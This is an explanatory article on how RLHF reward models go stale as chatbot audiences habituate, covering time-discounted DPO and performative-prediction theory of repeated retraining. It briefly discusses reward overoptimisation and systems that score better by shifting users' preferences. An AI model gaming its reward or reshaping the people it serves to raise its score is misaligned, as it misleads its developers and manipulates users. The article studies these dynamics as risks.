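# Frozen Reward Models and Audiences Whose Reactions Change After Deployment

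## What a reward model records and how an audience can change

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, above all chatbots, on what people like. Developers collect human judgments of AI outputs and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a new output. They then train a second model, the policy, to produce outputs that score highly, and this is the chatbot the public uses. The judgments come from a particular group of people over a few weeks, but the chatbot may stay in use for much longer, and its users read a great deal of what it writes. If their reactions change, a frozen reward model (one that nobody updates) still scores outputs by the old reactions.

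The phrase "rather than" is a small example. Used once in an answer, it reads as careful, because the writer seems to have considered an alternative and rejected it. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) found that the phrase appeared about eight times in the average language technology paper in 2026, about seven times as often as in 2019. Two experienced reviewers, who did not know which year each sentence came from, found 11.5% and 8.3% of the 2026 uses annoying and almost none of the 2019 ones. Yet people who compare single answers favour the phrase. In two public collections of human choices, the odds that raters picked an answer were 1.37 and 1.24 times as high when it contained "rather than", after adjusting for length. Four open reward models also scored a sentence higher with its "rather than" clause than with a neutral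 clause of the same length.

Some of the annoyance can arise without any change in the reader. If each use independently annoys with probability p, a paper with k uses contains at least one annoying use with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.115, that is 62% with eight uses and over 99% with fifty. Readers may also change, but the evidence here is thin. One of the two reviewers felt the phrase growing more irritating as the labelling went on, but the share of uses that this reviewer marked as annoying stayed roughly flat. A rater who compares two answers once can't record how annoyance accumulates over many uses or how a reader's reaction changes. The same limit applies to the "little goblin" that, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), could be charming in one chatbot answer but became hard to miss as goblins appeared more often.

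### From a choice between two answers to a trained policy

Developers start with a language model they have already trained to follow instructions, and they keep an unchanged copy of it, called the reference model. For each prompt, the model produces two answers and a person picks the better one. Nathan Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that professional workforces make most of these choices for the popular chatbots, though some products also show two answers side by side to ordinary users. Some interfaces ask how much better the preferred answer is, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly discard the rating and train only on which answer was preferred. The person only has to prefer the chosen answer to the other one, so both may be wrong.

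The reward model r turns these choices into a score for each answer. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, compare the score to an Elo rating in chess, which also predicts who will win from the gap between two numbers. Training adjusts r to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by maximising the sum of log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. Only differences enter the formula, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing, and no particular score marks an answer as good enough.

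The policy then learns to produce answers with high scores, under a restraint. As Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, describes it, this step maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity to maximise is the average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where π is the policy's probability of giving that answer, π_ref is the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Most RLHF systems in 2026 use some version of this KL penalty, according to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

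The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A slight preference among raters can thus become a strong habit in the policy. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to imitate the raters whom AI companies hire. These people chose between two scientific abstracts of similar length and content. One contained many words that Meta's Llama model uses far more after feedback training than before, and the other contained few. Across 4,039 usable ratings, the abstract with more such words won 52.4% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula that corresponds to a gap in reward of about 0.1, which nobody would notice in a single pair. With β = 0.1, though, the gap multiplies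 the odds of the favoured version by about 2.6, and with β = 0.02 by about 120. (The values of β are only for illustration, and real training seldom reaches the theoretical optimum.)

### What the record leaves out

The Bradley-Terry formula includes a prompt and two answers, but no variable for who chose between them, when, or what that person had read before. The raw data may well include some of this. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses the voting log of the public website Chatbot Arena, which has a timestamp and an anonymous voter identifier for every vote. But a standard reward model takes only the prompt and the answer as inputs, so training averages over everything else.

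Labels therefore carry equal weight whether a person is reading a chatbot's prose for the fifth time or the five-thousandth. Zamaraeva and colleagues point out that a reader sensitized by repetition is as realistic as a first-time reader, and that anyone collecting judgments of annoyance has to decide which to model. It isn't clear which way the usual practice errs. Professional raters may have read far more chatbot output than the public, in which case their labels record reactions that the public has yet to develop.

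Preference data also comes from a particular period. Lambert says a typical contract with a data vendor runs for about six weeks, with a delivery each week. Juzek and Ward's experiment offers a hint of how much that timing could matter. Before it began, they removed every abstract containing "delve" or any of 20 other notorious words, because a backlash against "delve" was already under way. In the remaining pairs, raters chose the favoured version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% when it didn't. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters may have noticed the word. They had not planned the comparison and ask for more data, but if they are right, the reward for a word depends on how well known it is as a mark of machine writing, which changes from year to year. Users' complaints about "delve" are weaker evidence of change over time, because they came mostly from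 richer countries, while most of the hired raters live elsewhere.

The record also covers only a rater's first reaction, because the rater reads an answer, chooses, and moves on to a different prompt. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) define a verbal tic as a recurrent expression only weakly tied to what the moment requires, and they note that identifying one takes repeated observations. A pair of short answers to one prompt seldom provides them.

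A person's true reaction can be written as u(y, h, t), where y is the output, h is everything relevant that the person has already seen, and t is the date. A reward model estimates something like the average of u over the raters' histories at the time of collection. The stale-reward mismatch is the gap between that estimate and the audience's current reaction to the same output. According to a post on Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, labellers' preferences change, every measurement of them carries some error, and "the system is always behind."

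### Changes in the policy and changes in the audience

Reward models can also go wrong when the audience has not changed. Munos and colleagues show that the scores a reward model learns depend on which policy produced the training pairs, because each score is an implicit comparison with the other answers in the data. Further training moves the policy towards answers unlike any that the raters judged, and the scores for those answers are extrapolations. If this goes far enough, the result is overoptimisation, which *Over Optimization* by Lambert explains as the score continuing to rise while real usefulness falls. The KL penalty is meant to limit this kind of error. It does not protect against a change in the audience, because a policy identical to the reference model incurs no penalty, however tired of it people have become.

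People can change for reasons unrelated to the system, such as a competitor releasing a better chatbot, slang aging, or newspapers teaching the public to spot a certain word. They can also change because of the system itself, since they spend hours a week reading its output. Research on recommender systems, which choose what people see online, models both kinds of change. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) contrasts models in which tastes drift regardless of what the system recommends with models in which each recommendation shifts the recipient's taste. Retraining on fresh data can at least catch up with outside drift, because the policy doesn't affect its course. When the system causes the change, however, the retrained policy changes the audience again.

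Developers can in principle tell these cases apart by showing an old output again to the people who first judged it. If they react as before and the reward model fails only on recent outputs, the policy has changed. A different reaction to the old output means the audience has changed. To learn whether the system caused that change, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use it or not and compare the two groups. This is harder in everyday use because many people have several chatbots. Chen and colleagues draw on adaptation-level theory, a psychological theory that people judge a thing against a reference built from everything similar they have met. On that account, a user's expectations of one chatbot blend the effects of its maker's releases and those of competitors, and no survey question will cleanly separate the two.

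### How familiarity moves a reaction

Habituation is the weakening of a reaction to a repeated stimulus. In an example from *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026), a person who keeps receiving near-identical phone notifications learns to dismiss them unread. Positive and negative reactions can both fade towards indifference, so a charming phrase becomes less charming and an irritating one less irritating. Hedonic adaptation, the return of pleasure to a baseline, is closely related. Curmei and colleagues collect some measurements of it, all on a 100-point scale. Listeners' happiness with a song fell by 15 points between the tenth second and the end of the first minute, and students' happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points over three days. These were short exposures to simple things, so the results are not a sound basis for estimating how quickly reactions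 to a chatbot fade.

Habituation can reduce a reader's liking for a phrase only to indifference, so it can't explain on its own why a charming phrase becomes grating. One possible explanation is sensitisation, in which a reaction grows stronger with repetition. Another is that the phrase acquires a meaning it did not have at first, such as "a machine wrote this".

Under the mere exposure effect, by contrast, people come to like a stimulus more because it has become familiar. In one advertising experiment that Curmei and colleagues describe, each additional showing of an invented product raised the rated attractiveness of its proportions by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the display drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain per showing fell to 0.03 points. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite a review of two decades of research in which the effect weakens and then reverses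 after many exposures. So the same person may come to like a phrase more at first and less later, and forecasting an audience's reaction to it requires knowing how often they have already encountered it.

A novelty effect is people's strong first reaction to a change, such as a new feature or tone of voice. It fades as they get used to the change. The first reaction can be delight or anger, so approval may fall or rise as it fades. Either way, approval moves towards the settled reaction, the one people have once they have fully adapted. Every noticeable update can restart this process, so the first week after a release is a poor time to measure lasting reactions.

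As people's standards rise, they reject answers they would once have accepted. Chen and colleagues model a voter who sees two answers of perceived quality q(a) and q(b) and has a threshold for acceptable quality. If both answers fall below the threshold, the voter rejects both; otherwise the voter picks the better one. If the answers have quality 6 and 5, a voter with a threshold of 4 picks the first, while a voter with a threshold of 7 rejects both, even though the first is still better. Their definition of a rising standard also covers voters who read more closely and notice more flaws. A rising standard lowers absolute judgments (is this good enough?), so a thumbs-up means different things in different years, but it should have little effect on relative judgments (which of these is better?).

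A standard that rises equally for every kind of answer therefore does little harm to a reward model trained on pairs. Habituation to one style is more serious because it weakens people's reaction to answers in that style but not to plainer ones. Suppose a playful answer starts with a lead of 1 over a plain one, and after months of playful answers it has a deficit of 1. The share of people who prefer the playful answer falls from 73% to 27%, but a frozen reward model still predicts 73% and keeps rewarding the policy for being playful.

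### Where approval is evidence and where it is the quality itself

How much harm a stale reward can do depends on what the approval stands for. A rater's approval of a piece of code is evidence of whether the code works, and developers can run the code to find out. Lambert gives an example of a request that a machine can only partly check: write a short poem about a goldfish, and start each sentence with the letter g. A few lines of software can check the letter, but no test suite can judge the poem's merit. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert sets poems by two chatbots about an optimistic goldfish side by side and asks which is better.

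If raters grow tired of code with a cheerful comment on every line and start marking it as incorrect, tests can show that their verdicts have drifted, because the code still runs. Developers can then correct the labels, or drop them and reward the test results directly. But if people grow tired of a type of joke and stop laughing, the joke is no longer funny to that audience, even though its words haven't changed. There is no further fact about its funniness to check the old reward or the new reaction against.

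Editors, critics and people who have never used the chatbot can also judge humour and style, and their judgments can show that regular users have come to differ from everyone else. But those judgments are still approval, only from a different audience, so they can't prove regular users wrong about what amuses them.

Most requests fall between the code and the joke. Wu and colleagues observe that a correct answer can still be tiresome to read, and automatic checks cover only correctness. To find out whether a reward model is out of date on other qualities, developers have to ask people again, and by then many of those people have used the system for months.

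## What goes wrong when the reward model is never updated

An example with invented numbers shows how a frozen reward model can go wrong. For each style of writing, let s be the share of a user's recent answers that were in that style. Playful answers (style A) have an appeal of 8 − 4s, and plain answers (style B) have an appeal of 6 − s. People like A more when it is new, but its appeal falls four times as fast with repetition.

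Before launch, nobody has seen much of either style, so s is zero for both, and the appeal to raters is 8 for A and 6 for B. If appeal is on the same scale as a Bradley-Terry reward, 88% of raters choose A. A policy that maximises this reward without restraint writes only in style A. As the users' recent share of A rises to 1, A's appeal falls to 4. If the policy had written only in style B, B's appeal would have settled at 5.

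The raters were right that A was the better style when they compared the two, and a thousand more raters in the same week would have confirmed it. The audience's reactions have since changed, but the answers haven't, so the reward model still gives every A answer an 8. A developer who watches only the reward score sees nothing wrong.

A mixture does better than either style alone. If a share p of the answers is in style A, the settled average is

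p(8 − 4p) + (1 − p)(6 − (1 − p)) = 5 + 4p − 5p²

This peaks at 5.8 when p = 0.4. The frozen model's average score for the same mixture is 8p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 2p, which keeps rising until p = 1.

| Share of style A | Frozen model's score | Settled appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| 0.4 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| 0.6 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 0.8 | 7.6 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

At the best mixture, A still has more appeal than B, by 6.4 to 5.4, so replacing a few more B answers with A answers would gain 1 point per replacement. But each replacement would also make all the other A answers a little more tiresome, which loses 1.6 points, and the remaining B answers a little fresher, which gains 0.6, so the net change is zero. A comparison of two answers measures only the first effect, even if the raters are regular users.

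The KL penalty helps only if the reference model happens to have a suitable mix of styles. If the reference model writes half its answers in each style, the settled appeal starts at 5.75, and any training on the frozen reward pushes p above 0.5 and lowers the appeal. With β = 1, p rises to 0.88 and the settled appeal drops to about 4.6. But if the reference model uses style A only 10% of the time, the same training raises p to 0.45 and the settled appeal from 5.35 to about 5.8.

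A short test after launch could easily miss the problem. Suppose "recent" means the last 100 answers and a new user has not yet seen any answers in either style. Over the first 100 answers, the average appeal is about 6.0 for an all-A policy and 5.5 for an all-B policy, so A would score higher in a test of that length. The all-B policy overtakes it in total appeal only after about 150 answers.

The straight lines in this example are the simplest choice, but real boredom may well be nonlinear. *Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance* (2024), a paper on recommender systems, simulates users who become bored with a category once it accounts for at least five of their last ten clicks. Under a threshold like that, a policy could use its most popular style almost half the time without losing anything, then lose a lot by using it slightly more often.

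### Giving each comparison a date

Developers who have gathered comparisons over several years can better account for changes in people's preferences without collecting new data. Ordinary training gives a comparison from three years ago the same weight as one from last week, so if people have changed their minds, the disagreement between old and new comparisons looks like noise. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to give newer comparisons more weight.

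Their method modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on human comparisons without building a separate reward model. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty also works in reverse, so any policy implies a reward:

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + a constant for each prompt

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, where the constant cancels, and adjusts the policy until the implied rewards fit the choices people made. There is no separate reward model to become outdated, but the policy itself now reflects those same past choices.

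Son and colleagues add time to the formula. In their dynamic Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a beats b at time t is σ(r(a, t) − r(b, t)), so the same pair of answers can get different verdicts in different years. The aim is to learn the reward at the present time, T. Training still fits a single reward function, but a comparison made at time t counts with weight

γ^(T − t − 1), with γ between 0 and 1

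Non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO) gives the newest comparisons a weight of 1. With γ = 0.95, comparisons 20 steps older count for 36% as much, and those 50 steps older for 8%. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

Discounting comparisons by age works only if they were collected on different dates. Comparisons from a single round all get the same weight, so discounting can't help a reward model that developers froze after that round. The policy also doesn't keep adapting once it is in use. Son and colleagues say that future users will meet a model fitted to past preferences.

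### What the guarantee covers

The theory makes no assumption about how preferences move, only about how far. Let θ(t) be the list of d parameters that describes the best policy at time t. The total distance this list travels has a limit, called the variation budget:

‖θ(2) − θ(1)‖ + ‖θ(3) − θ(2)‖ + … + ‖θ(T) − θ(T − 1)‖ ≤ B_T

Preferences may use up the budget in one sudden jump or in many small steps. The theorem then limits the regret, which is how much less present-day reward the trained policy earns than the best policy would. With n comparisons and γ = 1 − √(B_T / (dT)), the regret is, with high probability and leaving out logarithmic factors, at most of the order of

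d · √B_T · n^(−1/4)

When preferences are fixed, standard methods achieve an error bound that shrinks as n^(−1/2), where n is the number of data points, so halving the bound takes four times as much data. When preferences drift, halving the bound takes sixteen times as much.

If an audience's tastes keep drifting at a constant speed, the guarantee loosens as more data comes in. The proof assumes roughly the same number of comparisons in every period, so n can grow only if collection goes on for longer. Total drift, B_T, then grows in proportion to n, and the upper bound on regret rises as n^(1/4). More data tightens the bound only if B_T grows more slowly than the square root of n. This is a limitation of the proof, and it doesn't mean that the method gets worse with more data. The theorem also requires developers to know B_T in advance, and it covers only policies with a simple, log-linear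 form, which a full language model does not have.

### Experiments with simulated drift

The first test used an artificial problem with 16 possible answers and 100 time steps, each with 20 comparisons. Preferences stayed fixed for 33 steps, rotated gradually for another 33 until different features mattered, and then stayed fixed again. Son and colleagues measured how often each method's implied reward picked the preferred answer at step 101. Ordinary DPO did worst. NS-DPO got more than 80% right for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97. Another method, which drops all comparisons older than a set age, ended up about as accurate but needed more training and was more sensitive to the choice of age.

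They then trained a language model, Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, on three kinds of simulated drift:

- **Opinion surveys.** Answers to questions on global issues shifted gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. NS-DPO predicted more than 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with around 55% for methods that ignore time.
- **A change of judge.** One reward model labelled the earlier comparisons and a different one the later ones. When the switch came late and the two disagreed on most pairs, NS-DPO led by as much as 20 percentage points. When they disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, it did about as well as ordinary DPO.
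- **From helpfulness to safety.** The labels first favoured helpful answers and later favoured safe ones. With a gradual change, NS-DPO led by more than 10 points.

NS-DPO also matched ordinary DPO when there was no drift at all, so using it as a precaution appears to cost little.

Adding the time step to each prompt, so that the model could infer the trend, made little difference in the survey experiment. This is perhaps because the model had never seen a comparison labelled with the final step, and the step number doesn't indicate what people like. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) suggests giving the reward model a few examples of a person's choices, which are more informative. The model infers what that person wants now without retraining, but somebody still has to supply recent examples.

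These experiments show that discounting works when drift has the form the method assumes. They can't show how much real audiences drift, because the researchers created every change by switching or blending sets of labels. The score measures how accurately those labels were predicted, and nobody rated the trained models' outputs.

### How much to forget

Choosing γ means balancing two errors. Learning error comes from having a limited number of noisy comparisons, and tracking error comes from comparisons that describe people as they used to be. A low γ reduces tracking error by discarding old comparisons, but this leaves less data to average out the noise.

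Suppose developers estimate a style's appeal by averaging one noisy measurement per step, weighting each by γ raised to its age in steps. With γ = 0.95, the average age of the evidence is 19 steps, and averaging cuts the standard deviation of the noise to 16% of that in a single measurement. With γ = 0.5, the average age is only one step, but 58% of the noise remains. If appeal falls by 0.01 a step, the first estimate is on average 0.19 too high and the second only 0.01. Which estimate is more accurate depends on how noisy the measurements are.

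The theorem's formula for γ sets this balance. Four times as much drift over the same period doubles 1 − γ, which roughly halves the length of the memory. In the artificial problem, preferences travel a distance of about 3.1 with d = 8 and T = 101, so the formula gives γ of about 0.94, well inside the range that worked. But that calculation uses the path of the preferences, which the researchers had drawn themselves. In the sudden version of the helpfulness-to-safety experiment, they also set γ from the date of the change, using about 0.91 for a switch at step 51 and 0.76 for one at step 81. A developer would have to estimate the speed of drift from the same noisy comparisons, and would probably not notice a sudden change until enough new comparisons had come in.

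### When the system causes the drift

All of this treats changes in the audience as given. The variation budget applies regardless of why people changed, so old comparisons may well include changes that an earlier chatbot caused, and NS-DPO can learn from those. But NS-DPO looks for the policy that is best for the reward at time T, holding that reward fixed even though releasing the policy may change the reward.

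In the two-style example, suppose developers collect fresh comparisons after the audience has tired of the all-A policy. A discounted model now correctly puts B ahead by 6 to 4. But it can't predict that B will fall to 5 if the policy switches entirely to B, or that A will recover to 8 while nobody sees it. The scores of 6 and 4 hold only for an audience that has been reading A. The effect of repeated retraining in this situation is a question for performative prediction, the study of predictions that change what they predict.

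Researchers have long distinguished these cases in bandit problems, where an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) explains that an option's reward changes whether or not the algorithm chooses it in a "restless" bandit, but only when the algorithm chooses it in a "rested" one. NS-DPO treats preferences as restless. The two-style example is closer to a rested bandit, except that a style's reward also recovers while the style is not in use.

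Several later papers let the system affect its audience, though some do so only partly. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026), the policy's outputs influence the next reward model, but the true value of each output never changes. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets the reward itself depend on the policy in use. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) treat preferences as something that interaction with AI changes, and argue that alignment should govern how it changes them.

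Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, come closest to the case of a frozen record. They model a personal assistant that keeps a record M of its user's values V. The user's values move towards social conditions E, which keep changing, but the assistant also pulls them back towards the record:

dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)
dM/dt = λ(V − M)

If conditions change at a constant rate v and the assistant updates its record of the user at rate λ, the gap between the user and the record settles at v/λ. With the default values, v = 0.002 and λ = 0.1, the gap is 0.02. Updating ten times more slowly raises it to 0.2, and if updating stops, the gap grows for as long as conditions keep changing.

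A frozen record also slows changes in the user's values in this model. When λ is zero, the equations imply that the user's values change at only w/(α + w) of the speed at which conditions change, which is one third with the defaults of w = 0.05 and α = 0.1. A small mismatch between a record and its user can therefore be a bad sign, because the user may have stopped changing because of the assistant. Tomašev and colleagues describe a related "trust trap" in their model, in which people rely on an assistant as long as it agrees with them, even when neither matches the world. They suggest faster updating as a remedy, but warn that it could make the system oscillate.

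In this model, people move towards what the system gives them, which is the opposite of habituation. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar assumption about a model that developers repeatedly retrain on the outputs its users select. After each round, users' preferences shift towards the model's average output. This can cause lock-in, where an early advantage for one kind of output grows until that kind dominates. In one run, simulated users began with a preference for aeroplanes, and the share of aeroplanes among the generated images rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When users began with a preference for cats, cats came to dominate instead. When 90% of each round's training data came from a balanced set of real photographs, the mix of images stayed nearly even in both cases.

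The experiment provides little evidence about changing preferences, however. Users' preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, so at least 80% of the original preference remained at the end. The same lock-in would almost certainly have occurred if users' preferences had never changed. The proof that enough real data leads to a single stable outcome doesn't cover the experiment either. With the settings Wei and colleagues used, the proof's worst-case condition holds only if fewer than one image in ten billion is user-selected, whereas the stable runs used one in ten.

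None of these papers measured how real people respond to repeated outputs, and whether freezing does harm depends on whether repetition makes people like a style more or less. If people grew fonder of playful answers the more they read, so that style A's appeal were 8 + s, the all-A policy would settle at 9. The frozen model would still be out of date, but training against it would have led to the right style.

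## What happens when the reward model is retrained on the latest reactions

Suppose users of the all-A chatbot in the two-style example have tired of its playful answers, and the developers collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model on them. Users now prefer plain answers, which have an appeal of 6, to playful ones, which have an appeal of 4. A policy that maximises the new reward without restraint writes only plain answers, so average appeal rises from 4 to 6. It then settles at 5 as users get used to plain answers, while the appeal of playful answers, unseen for a while, recovers to 8. The next round of collection and retraining brings playful answers back, and average appeal rises from 5 to 8 before falling to 4 again.

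Each reward model accurately predicts the judgments of the people it learned from, and each launch shows a gain of 2 or 3 points. Over a full cycle, however, habituation cancels the 5 points gained from launches. Settled appeal averages 4.5, which is higher than the frozen model's 4 but lower than the 5 that always writing plain answers would have given.

How much users lose depends on how long each release lasts. If "recent" means the last 100 answers, as before, switching styles every 100 answers gives an average appeal of 5.75, because users are in effect getting variety. If each release lasts 1,000 answers, the average falls to about 4.6.

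### Retraining as a repeated map

A bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default, so it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) opens with this example and builds a general theory of models that change the data their developers will later train on. Predictions can also be self-defeating, which is closer to what happens with habituation. In an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a navigation system recommends the fastest way home from a concert, and so many drivers take that route that it is no longer the fastest.

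Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data people produce once they have reacted to that model. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a piece of data z. Retraining then turns each model into the next one:

θ(next) = the θ′ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ′) over data from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the reactions it produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower average loss when each is judged on the data it would itself produce. Developers can test for stability with the model's own data, by checking whether another model would suit the current audience better. To test for optimality, they have to judge every alternative by the audience it would create, which Kehrenberg and colleagues point out makes the optimum much harder to find and verify.

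Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. A feature X is either +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + (μ + εθ)X. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, a model that ignored its own influence would use θ = 0.2. The stable value is μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where the predicted probability equals the true one. The optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33. At that value the model overstates the bias, which is about 0.27, but its squared error is lower than at the stable value because a more extreme prediction makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict.

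An optimal system therefore isn't necessarily good for its audience, because it can do better on its measure by changing people. In simulations by Curmei and colleagues, one recommender offered only items in the direction the user's taste had just moved. When exposure increased liking, it beat a standard recommender on both of the usual metrics, average ratings and diversity of consumption, because it kept pushing the user's taste further in that direction. Curmei and colleagues call this arguably undesirable.

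### When repeated retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the audience's reaction is weak enough. Their condition is ε < γ/β. These letters have nothing to do with the KL weight β or the discount factor γ in the earlier formulas:

- **ε, sensitivity**, limits how much the data can change when the model changes. If the settings of two models differ by a distance d, the data they produce differ by at most εd. The measure of difference is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other.
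- **γ, strong convexity**, is the minimum curvature of the loss. A high value means that the data point firmly to one best model.
- **β, smoothness**, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data changes.

If two different models are each retrained on the data they produce, the new models are at most εβ/γ times as far apart as the old ones. If that factor is 0.5, the distance to the stable model at least halves every round, and after seven rounds less than 1% of the original distance remains. If the factor is 1 or more, retraining may never settle.

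Without a strongly convex loss, retraining can alternate between extremes forever, however weakly the audience reacts. This is why the policy switches completely between styles A and B. If a share p of answers is in style A, the expected reward is p times A's score plus (1 − p) times B's. This is a straight line in p, so its maximum is at one end, and even a tiny lead in score moves the policy entirely to the leading style. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 when the model's setting is below ½ and 0 otherwise. Retraining alternates between settings of 1 and 0 indefinitely, although the best setting is ½.

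Under similar conditions, every stable model lies close to every optimal one. The 2026 paper *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* lists later extensions and credits earlier work with an algorithm that finds a stable policy in reinforcement learning when the environment responds weakly. But large neural networks don't have strongly convex losses, so none of these theorems guarantees that a particular chatbot will stabilize.

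### Smaller steps in the two-style example

Developers can avoid wholesale switches by limiting how far each retraining moves the policy. When users have settled into a share p of playful answers, A's appeal is 8 − 4p and B's is 5 + p, so A leads by 3 − 5p. Suppose each retraining changes the share in proportion to that lead:

p(next) = p + η(3 − 5p)

where η is the step size and p stays between 0 and 1. The stable point is p = 0.6, where both styles have an appeal of 5.6 and users have no reason to ask for more of either. Each round multiplies the distance from 0.6 by 1 − 5η.

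| Step size η | Multiplier | Shares of style A, starting from all A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1, 0.8, 0.7, 0.65, towards 0.6 |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | 1, 0.4, 0.7, 0.55, towards 0.6 |
| 0.4 | −1 | 1, 0.2, 1, 0.2, without end |

Retraining therefore converges for any η below 0.4. Above 0.4, the share swings more and more widely, even if it starts close to 0.6. With η = 0.5, it goes from 0.65 to 0.53, 0.71, 0.43 and 0.85, and ends up alternating between 0 and 1.

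Gradual retraining corrects most of the frozen model's error here. It raises settled appeal from 4 to 5.6, and the best possible is 5.8, at p = 0.4. But retraining can't find that optimum, and would move away from it. If developers released the 0.4 mixture, users would still prefer A, and a retraining with η = 0.1 would raise A's share to 0.5. Average appeal would rise from 5.8 to 5.9 at launch, then settle at 5.75. Later rounds would lower settled appeal to 5.6, even though each would also raise appeal at launch.

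In RLHF, the curvature comes from the KL penalty. Suppose developers start every round of retraining from the same reference model, which writes half its answers in each style. The first reward model, based on people who are new to both styles, gives the playful style a lead of 2. With a KL weight of 2, the share of playful answers over successive rounds is 0.73, 0.42, 0.61, 0.49 and 0.57, and it settles near 0.54, with an appeal of about 5.7. With a weight of 1, the share ends up alternating between about 0.88 and 0.20, and the settled appeal of those two policies is about 4.6 and 5.6. The weaker penalty might look harmless in a single round of training, because the instability only appears when the audience's reaction feeds into the next round.

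### Audiences that adapt slowly

These calculations assume that users adapt fully before developers collect new reactions. If developers collect them too soon, they mostly measure the effect of novelty. After a switch from all B to all A, users still prefer playful answers for the first 60 they receive, so reactions collected during that period will seem to support the switch.

*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) extends the theory to audiences whose reactions depend on their past as well as on the current model. It compares retraining after every round with delayed retraining, which waits until people's reactions to the current model have nearly settled. Both methods reach a stable point under suitable conditions, and retraining every round has the better general guarantee for how quickly it does so. But when groups of people learn about a new model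 at different times, the two methods take a similar number of rounds, and delayed retraining needs fewer retrainings.

Past exposure can also make an audience more sensitive than it first appears. In one of their examples, a number d describes the audience's state, and the developer always sets the model θ equal to the latest d. The audience then moves to

d(next) = 1 + εd + εθ

If reactions depended only on the current model, retraining would converge for any ε below 1. With the memory term εd, it converges only for ε below ½, because the reaction to a change in the model starts at ε times the change but builds up to ε/(1 − ε) times the change if the new model stays in place. For ε = 0.6, the reaction grows from 0.6 to 1.5 times the change. A developer who judged sensitivity by the first week after a release would expect retraining to converge, but it would diverge.

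### Training on the latest reactions or on all of them

Developers can also reduce the swings by keeping old data. In the example where the model bounces between 0 and 1, the developer could fit each new model to every outcome so far instead of only the latest. Starting from 0, the settings would then be 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4, and they would eventually converge on 0.5.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) generalises this idea to any learning rule with "no regret", meaning that over time its average loss is no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. If a developer picks at random from all the models such a rule has produced, the resulting mixture is performatively stable, however strongly or abruptly people react. A single stable model may not exist, and even when one does, finding it can be computationally intractable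 once εβ/γ is well above 1.

Wholesale switching does have regret. When A is in use, A scores 4 and B scores 6, and when B is in use, A scores 8 and B scores 5. The policy in use thus averages 4.5, but a policy that always wrote in style A would have averaged 6 on the same reactions. Users of an all-A chatbot would actually settle at 4. Regret misses this because it measures performance only on the reactions people actually had, and like performative stability, it doesn't account for how a different policy would change them. A mixture with no regret is consistent with its audience, but a different mixture might leave the audience happier.

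Discounting old comparisons quickly reduces the reward model's error when people's tastes drift for outside reasons. But if the system itself causes the drift, old comparisons limit how much each retraining changes the reward model, so discounting them quickly makes the model more likely to swing.

### An audience that always wants a little more

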